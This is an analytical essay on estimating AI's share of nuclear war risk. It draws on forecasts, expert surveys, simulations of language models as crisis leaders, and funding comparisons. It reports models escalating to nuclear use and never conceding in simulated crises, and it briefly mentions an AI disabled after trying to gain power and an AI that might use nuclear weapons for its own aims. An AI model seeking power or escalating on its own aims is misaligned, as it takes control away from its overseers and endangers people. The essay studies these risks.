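*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports forecasts of how far AI will spread into nuclear forces, from a project by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and the forecasting website Metaculus. Forecasters drawn from the top 2% on the site gave a 20% chance that a neural network would be an essential part of the United States' nuclear command systems by 2028, and a 15% chance for China's.

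These figures are lower than the forecasters' expectations of adoption, because the question also required credible public reports by 2038. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that the United States would adopt neural networks and a 35% chance that the public would then find out, which multiply to 21%. For China, the same person gave 70% and 15%, or about 11%. Reading the published figures as forecasts of adoption would therefore understate the chance for both countries and wrongly rank the United States above China.

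AI in nuclear command can add to the risk of war only if it is adopted, so its share of the risk depends on the chance of adoption. Suppose it would multiply the chance of war by 1.5. If the chance of adoption is 60%, the average risk is 1.3 times the baseline (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1.5), and AI in nuclear command accounts for 23% of it. If the chance of adoption is 20%, the average risk is 1.1 times the baseline and the share is 9%. Wehsener and colleagues provide evidence about adoption but none about the multiplier of 1.5.

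The project also covered some possible steps towards war. The forecasters gave a 19% chance of an air or naval incident between American and Chinese forces before 2028, and a 27% chance of Chinese military action that kills at least five people in contested territory. They gave a 5% chance that China would abandon its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The project had no question about the chance of nuclear war, or about how any of these probabilities would change without AI.

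Conditional questions come closer to supplying the numbers. Besides asking about an invasion of Taiwan, Williams and colleagues asked participants how their forecast of nuclear catastrophe would change if ballistic missile submarines became easier to detect, which is one of the main ways AI could threaten a state's ability to retaliate. The median participant would not have changed their forecast in response to the submarine question.

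According to a footnote, such answers should not be treated as causal effects. Submarines are a better case than most, because their ability to hide depends more on physics and engineering than on how hostile governments are. The result is therefore modest evidence that informed people expect little extra risk from this route. It doesn't cover land-based launchers, and many participants may have doubted that better detection would lead to a catastrophe within twenty years.

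People also find conditional forecasts difficult. Williams and colleagues dropped at least one answer from 50 of their 151 participants because it was incoherent or contradicted the participant's written reasons. It is incoherent, for example, to say that a catastrophe would become less likely if an event happened and also less likely if it didn't.

The same survey's policy questions were better suited to measuring AI's effect. Although the results are reported as the risk of nuclear war if a policy is adopted, the researchers told participants to count only what each policy would do, not what its adoption would reveal about the world. One of the six general policies concerned AI. Under it, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would agree on how to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and stop using high-risk models there.

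The percentage by which such a policy cuts the risk is already an attributable share, measured against a baseline in which the policy's rules apply. The median superforecaster thought that all six policies together would cut the risk by 42%, and the median expert thought they would cut it by 50%. But most of the package, including the crisis communications network, has nothing to do with AI. The AI policy also leaves out what AI does outside nuclear command, such as tracking launchers or worsening rivalry.

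In the study of extinction risk from AI by McCaslin and colleagues, one of the most informative events was that developers had to disable an expensive AI system because it had tried to gain power. News of this would rightly make a forecaster more worried, but forbidding developers to disable the system would not make anyone safer. A similar study of nuclear war could show which AI developments are worth watching, but not how much risk each one causes.

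Kwong and colleagues' method could be adapted to measure AI's effect. In 2024 they held three workshops where 36 experts considered invented crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. The experts estimated the chance of each later step, including 100 further deaths, a nuclear alert by America's adversary and the adversary's first nuclear detonation. If experts considered each crisis twice, once with AI frozen at today's level and once with continued progress, the ratio of the two results would be an estimate of the multiplier.

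For instance, an expert might give the three steps chances of 50%, 30% and 10% with AI frozen, so that 1.5% of such crises reach nuclear use. With continued progress, the expert might raise the chance of an alert to 40% and of nuclear use to 12%, because leaders fear for their weapons and have less time to think. That gives 2.4%, a multiplier of 1.6 and a share of 37.5%. The 50% cancels out, so the expert could be badly wrong about it without affecting the share. Such an exercise would miss any effect of AI on how often crises begin.

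### Language models in simulated crises

Simulations can supply the large number of nuclear crises that history lacks. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented states, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns.

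In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Whichever side escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A nuclear action also had a 5–15% chance of an accident that escalated it by up to three steps.

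At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for limited strikes, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack on the other's homeland. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

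The 95% figure is easy to misread because it is used for two different outcomes and is a rate per game rather than per leader. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to nuclear threats and alerts in the headline, then quotes Payne applying it to tactical nuclear use. Both are correct. Claude used tactical weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%, an average of about 76%. If two leaders each have a 76% chance of using them, and decide independently, at least one will do so in 94% of games.

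*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found a far lower rate with a different test. It asked eight language models to recommend one of five responses to a crisis, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8–22% of answers.

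Part of the gap comes from counting nuclear use per game rather than per decision. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions each, so even a 2% chance of nuclear use per decision would lead to it in almost half of the games. The rest presumably comes from the studies' designs. Payne's models faced an opponent that retaliated, rules that rewarded escalation and sometimes a deadline, while those in the other study answered a single question. GPT-5.2 was the only model tested in both studies.

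Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers were unstable. They put each escalation question to a model five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of questions. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea but only 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy between states, but the variation makes any single rate of nuclear use hard to interpret.

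A more basic problem is that neither study included human players, so the simulations are consistent with very different values for AI's share. If people in Payne's games had used nuclear weapons 90% of the time, replacing them with language models would have multiplied the rate by 1.06, and AI's share would be 5%. If people had done so 5% of the time, the multiplier would be 19 and the share 95%.

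Even with human players, the games would measure the effect of replacing leaders with language models, which Singer thinks no government will do. Singer argues in AI Frontiers that armed forces want AI for finding and hitting moving targets, whereas nuclear weapons are meant for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. All sides used AI in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, and American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. But Singer finds no link between that use of AI and the fears about AI and nuclear decisions.

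Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but expects them to help choose targets and judge whether a crisis will escalate. Jensen and colleagues recommend research on whether models' tendencies change what people decide. An experiment could test this by giving some teams of human players an AI adviser and others none, then comparing how often they used nuclear weapons. The result would provide a multiplier for bad advice, but not for arms races or vulnerable arsenals.

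### A worked range

None of these surveys, forecasts and simulations gives a figure for how much AI as a whole multiplies the chance of nuclear war, so any multiplier is an assumption. The table applies four multipliers to the median forecasts of nuclear catastrophe before 2045, on the assumption that those forecasts include the full effect of AI.

| AI multiplies the risk by | AI's share | Points due to AI, if the actual risk is 5% | Points due to AI, if the actual risk is 1% |
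|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 1.7 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 67% | 3.3 | 0.67 |

A forecaster could build a multiplier by combining the separate ways AI might affect the risk. Singer gives no sizes for the effects of arms races, miscalculation and shorter decision times, but if each independently raised the risk by 10%, the multiplier would be 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.33, and AI's share of the risk would be 25%. If AI also prevented a tenth of the remaining wars, for example by exposing false alarms, the multiplier would fall to 1.2 and the share to 17%. The three effects overlap, since hurried leaders miscalculate more, so 1.33 may count some of the danger twice. The evidence also doesn't rule out a multiplier below 1, which would mean that AI lowers the risk.

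A forecaster who considers all four multipliers in the table equally likely still has to decide which probability to hold fixed. If they fix the actual risk at 5%, the average risk without further AI progress is 3%, and AI's share is 40%. If they instead start from a historical rate and multiply it, the average multiplier is 1.9 and the share is 47%. The shares differ because large multipliers count for more when they multiply a fixed baseline than when they divide a fixed total.

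The choice of baseline and the rule for dividing risk among joint causes can matter almost as much as the multiplier. Suppose, for illustration, that the actual risk is 5%, and that it would be 4% with slower AI progress, 2.5% with no further progress, and 1.5% with well-governed AI. AI's share of the risk would then be 20%, 50% or 70%, depending on the baseline.

For the division rule, suppose the 5% is the risk with both AI progress and intense rivalry. The risk would be 2.5% without AI progress, 1.5% without the rivalry and 1% without either. Removing AI progress while the rivalry continues lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points, but removing it after the rivalry has ended lowers the risk by only 0.5. The Shapley value for AI progress is the average of these two reductions, 1.5 points.

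| What varies | What stays fixed | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| The multiplier, from 1.1 to 3 | Baseline of no further progress, with no division between causes | 9% to 67% |
| The baseline, from slower progress to well-governed AI | Actual risk of 5%, with no division between causes | 20% to 70% |
| The division rule, from removing AI last to removing it first (Shapley value: 30%) | Actual risk of 5%, baseline of no further progress | 10% to 50% |

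Two forecasters who attribute 20% and 70% of the risk to AI may therefore agree about every probability in the example. They can check by stating their baselines and whether they have divided the joint part of the risk. If one still thinks AI raises the risk by a tenth and the other thinks AI triples it, they disagree about AI's actual effect, and no existing evidence comes close to settling that disagreement.

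## What the shares can and cannot tell someone setting priorities

People who ask what caused the island war may want to know different things. A forecaster wants to know how large a problem military AI is. A tribunal wants to know who is responsible, and a donor with $10 million wants to know what would prevent the next such war. AI's share of the risk answers the forecaster's question, but people often use it to answer the other two.

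The donor should perhaps fund something that isn't on any list of causes. For example, a direct line between the two capitals might have corrected the leader's mistake about the radar station without ending the AI race or the quarrel, or removing the arsenals.

Where a project does act on a cause, its value depends on the size of the cause and how much of it the project can remove. In the example where the chance of war is 20%, removing AI would lower it by 12 percentage points and ending intense rivalry would lower it by 16. If $10 million of work on AI could eliminate a thousandth of AI's contribution, it would lower the chance of war by 0.012 percentage points. If the same sum spent on diplomacy could eliminate a ten-thousandth of rivalry's contribution, it would lower the chance by 0.0016 points. The AI work would then reduce the risk by 7.5 times as much, even though AI is the smaller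 cause.

Levine objects to a similar shortcut in public health, where some people rank risk factors by their shares even when nobody has proposed a way to reduce those factors. She thinks policymakers first need to know which interventions exist, what their risks and benefits are, and whether one factor can change while the others stay the same.

A share can still rule out problems too small to be worth much effort. But AI's net share may understate how much regulating AI could reduce the risk, because rules that limited its dangerous uses and kept its protective ones could prevent more wars than abolishing AI would.

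### Three projects compared

Suppose the donor can spend the $10 million on a crisis hotline, on securing a limit on AI in nuclear command, or on general AI safety work (research to keep advanced systems under human control). As in the earlier example, the chance of a global catastrophe this century is 9%. AI-caused nuclear wars account for 2 percentage points of that, other AI catastrophes for 3, and other nuclear wars for 4. The table gives invented figures for how many catastrophes each project would prevent in a million possible centuries.

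| Project | AI catastrophes without nuclear war | AI-caused nuclear wars | Other nuclear wars | Total prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 0 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Limit on AI in nuclear command | 0 | 70 | −10 | 60 |
| General AI safety work | 80 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

The hotline helps in a crisis whether or not AI contributed to it. The limit prevents more AI-caused wars, but it also allows ten wars that AI would have prevented by catching false alarms. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and thinks China and the United States should also weigh AI's potential benefits. AI safety work prevents a few nuclear wars too, because a system under control won't start one for its own ends.

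The hotline comes first here, but only narrowly. If it prevented half as many wars, it would come last.

Someone who funds only AI work would count the first two columns, and someone who funds only nuclear work would count the second and third. They would rank the projects very differently:

| Project | Counted as AI risk | Counted as nuclear risk | Both counts added | Each catastrophe counted once |
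|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 40 | 100 | 140 | 100 |
| Limit on AI in nuclear command | 70 | 60 | 130 | 60 |
| General AI safety work | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90 |

The AI funder would rank the hotline last and the nuclear funder would rank it first. Adding their counts doesn't help, because wars that belong to both categories are counted twice. Most of the wars the limit prevents belong to both, and only for that reason does it move ahead of AI safety work.

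Counting AI-caused nuclear wars as AI risk instead of nuclear risk makes AI look like the bigger problem. It doesn't change the last column of the table, because each project prevents the same catastrophes under either label.

The classification of AI-caused nuclear wars can still affect funding. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* quotes Ord's advice that, when nobody knows which risk is easiest to reduce, the world should give each risk resources in proportion to its contribution to the total. With $90 million to divide, AI would get $30 million if AI-caused nuclear wars counted as nuclear and $50 million if they counted as AI. Anyone using this rule should apply it separately to the three groups of catastrophes, which gives $30 million to AI catastrophes without nuclear war, $20 million to AI-caused nuclear wars and $40 million to other nuclear wars.

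The donor should also credit a project only with what it adds to existing plans. After a summit in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A campaign for such a channel would therefore achieve less now than a year earlier. Exercises that get officials used to the channel might achieve more, in line with Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

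More remains to be done to limit AI in nuclear command. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control was not a formal agreement. The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not AI elsewhere in the command system, a distinction drawn in RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Kimball wants a formal and ideally binding commitment, and automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggests that the US and Chinese governments should also discuss how to handle AI errors.

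### When two programmes claim the same war

Suppose one charity spends $4 million installing the hotline and another spends $6 million training officials to use it, and neither the line nor the training is any use without the other. Each charity can truthfully say that without its work none of the 100 catastrophes would have been prevented, so a donor who adds their claims will expect 200. Each charity's work will also look too cheap if it counts only its own spending. Preventing 100 catastrophes in a million possible centuries means a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing one in ours, so the combined $10 million works out to $100 billion per catastrophe prevented, but the charities' separate figures would be $40 billion and $60 billion.

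Programmes can also overlap because either one would be enough to prevent the same war. The hotline alone prevents 100 catastrophes and the limit on AI alone prevents 60. Suppose that 25 wars are counted in both totals because they begin with an AI false alarm, which the limit would remove and a phone call would expose. The two programmes together then prevent 135 catastrophes rather than the full 160.

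This overlap can change which project the donor should choose next. If the limit is already in force, the hotline prevents only 75 more catastrophes, so AI safety work, at 90, becomes the better choice. Once both programmes are running, removing the hotline would allow 75 more catastrophes, and removing the limit would allow 35. These figures add up to 110 because neither includes the 25 wars that either programme would stop on its own. Shapley values would divide the full 135 between the two programmes, which makes them suitable for sharing credit in an annual report but not for choosing the next project.

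### Should nuclear work or AI work come first?

Work to reduce nuclear risk looks unpromising to someone who cares only about existential catastrophes caused directly by nuclear weapons. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, guesses in *Nuclear weapons problem profile* that nuclear war carries an existential risk of about 0.01%. Supporters of this work reply that even a war most of humanity survived could make other dangers worse.

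*8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk* explains how priorities depend on which harm a donor worries about. A donor worried about a nuclear winter that kills almost everyone would concentrate on wars with many large warheads aimed at densely populated areas. One worried about indirect effects would also care about ten detonations over cities or 400 on missile silos, since either could upset relations between great powers or lead to riskier development of AI and biological weapons.

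Estimates of the indirect risk differ. The profile's guess is that knock-on effects are no more likely than direct ones to end in existential catastrophe. But a comment on *Nuclear weapons safety and security career review* quotes 80,000 Hours as putting the indirect risk at about ten times the direct risk. The commenter thinks this hardly matters, because they estimate the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion.

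Multiplying the direct risk by ten is a poor method, though, because the indirect risk depends on how dangerous other technologies are. It is better to multiply the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by the change it would cause in other risks. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put that chance at 4% by 2100. If such a catastrophe raised all other existential risk by one percentage point, the expected increase would be 0.04 points, four times the profile's 0.01%. But according to the profile, survivors might also be more careful, or technology might advance more slowly. If other risks fell by a point instead, the expected decrease would also be 0.04 points.

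Including indirect effects is therefore right, but they don't clearly favour nuclear work. Someone mainly concerned with people alive today doesn't need these effects to justify nuclear work, since a war could kill a tenth of humanity.

The argument for prioritizing AI is that it drives several risks at once. One commenter on the profile weakly guesses that AI-linked risks account for most of the risk of nuclear war over the next 30 years or so. Another objects that broader categories always include more risk. AI as a whole poses more existential risk than language models, computers pose more than AI, and subatomic particles pose the most, but that doesn't mean subatomic particles should get the most money.

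AI's many effects are a reason to favour AI work only if one project can reduce several of them. Research on keeping AI systems under control would not have prevented the island war, because the tracking software did what its makers wanted. Slower AI development might have prevented it, and might also reduce the risk of losing control. The argument therefore supports slowing AI down, if that is feasible, more strongly than AI safety work in general.

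Reducing rivalry between great powers would also help with several risks, but Ord warned that such factors may be too diffuse for one person's effort to change. According to 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, lower tension would reduce the risks from conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and future technologies. But its guess is that cutting the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times as hard as cutting a specific risk by that amount. Reducing five risks at a tenth of the rate would do half as much good, so working on great-power conflict makes sense only for people who would be at least two or three times as effective there.

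The page calls this calculation very rough, and it may overstate the value of work on conflict. Cutting conflict by 10% reduces only the part of each risk that conflict causes. If conflict causes a third of each of five equal risks, this achieves 5/3 as much as cutting one of those risks by 10%. If it is also ten times as hard, work on conflict is one-sixth as effective as work on the single risk. The attributable share, here a third, is useful as one input to this comparison.

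The field is also crowded. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 13,000 people work on relevant aspects of great-power war, compared with an older estimate of 400 working on existential risks from AI. Researchers disagree about basic questions, such as when deterrence works, so well-meant advice could do harm. Although the problem is diffuse, 80,000 Hours recommends some specific measures, including hotlines.

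Kempkey and colleagues propose looking for conditions that several routes to catastrophe share. Shorter decision times, for instance, make a small war more likely to escalate and a great-power crisis more likely to become a war, so giving leaders more time would help with both. They conclude that these conditions deserve the highest priority, all else being equal.

Projects rarely differ only in how many routes they affect. Suppose one project weakens a condition that drives three routes, each with a 1% risk, and cuts each risk by a hundredth. Total risk falls by 0.03 percentage points. Another project for the same money might cut the risk of a single 1% route by a twentieth, which would lower total risk by 0.05 points. Kempkey and colleagues judge the direction of most effects but not their size, and they leave tractability to further research. Their list is therefore a good guide to what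 to investigate first, but not yet to what to fund.

Of the five conditions, decision time looks fairly easy to improve, since governments can install hotlines and give up plans for immediate retaliation. The spread of AI capabilities may matter more, but nobody can recall a powerful model once its developer has published it.

Neglect also varies within a field. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* puts spending on nuclear risk at around $1 billion a year after adjusting for quality, and philanthropic spending at about $30 million. According to the fuller profile, governments concentrate on terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons to new states, and pay little attention to preventing a large nuclear war. Work on crises between nuclear powers could therefore be neglected even though nuclear risk as a whole is not.

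### When attribution is needed

A tribunal assigning responsibility for a war should start with the but-for test, which excludes anyone whose actions made no difference. That will still leave too many people, so the tribunal then has to ask what each of them could have foreseen and what they could have done differently. Shapley values don't reflect foresight or choice. If investigators can't establish whether the war would have happened without AI, the probability of necessity is the right measure of their uncertainty.

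When adding up risks, it is best to count each catastrophe in only one category and report AI-caused nuclear war separately, so that readers can move it to another category.

Institutions dividing up work should ask who can reduce the danger, which may have little to do with who caused it. Armed forces decide what software enters their warning systems, and foreign ministries can negotiate a hotline. If the danger is that an AI system might use nuclear weapons for its own aims, most of the work belongs with AI developers and safety researchers. *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk* notes that changing political leaders' willingness to launch would be roughly useless against such a system, but making many nuclear weapons harder to detonate might help.

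Funders can label research by its purpose. The same essay suggests that money for a study of old nuclear treaties might count as AI funding if the study's main aim is to inform AI governance. Each route from AI to nuclear war also needs a named institution responsible for it, or AI agencies and nuclear agencies may each assume that the other is dealing with it.
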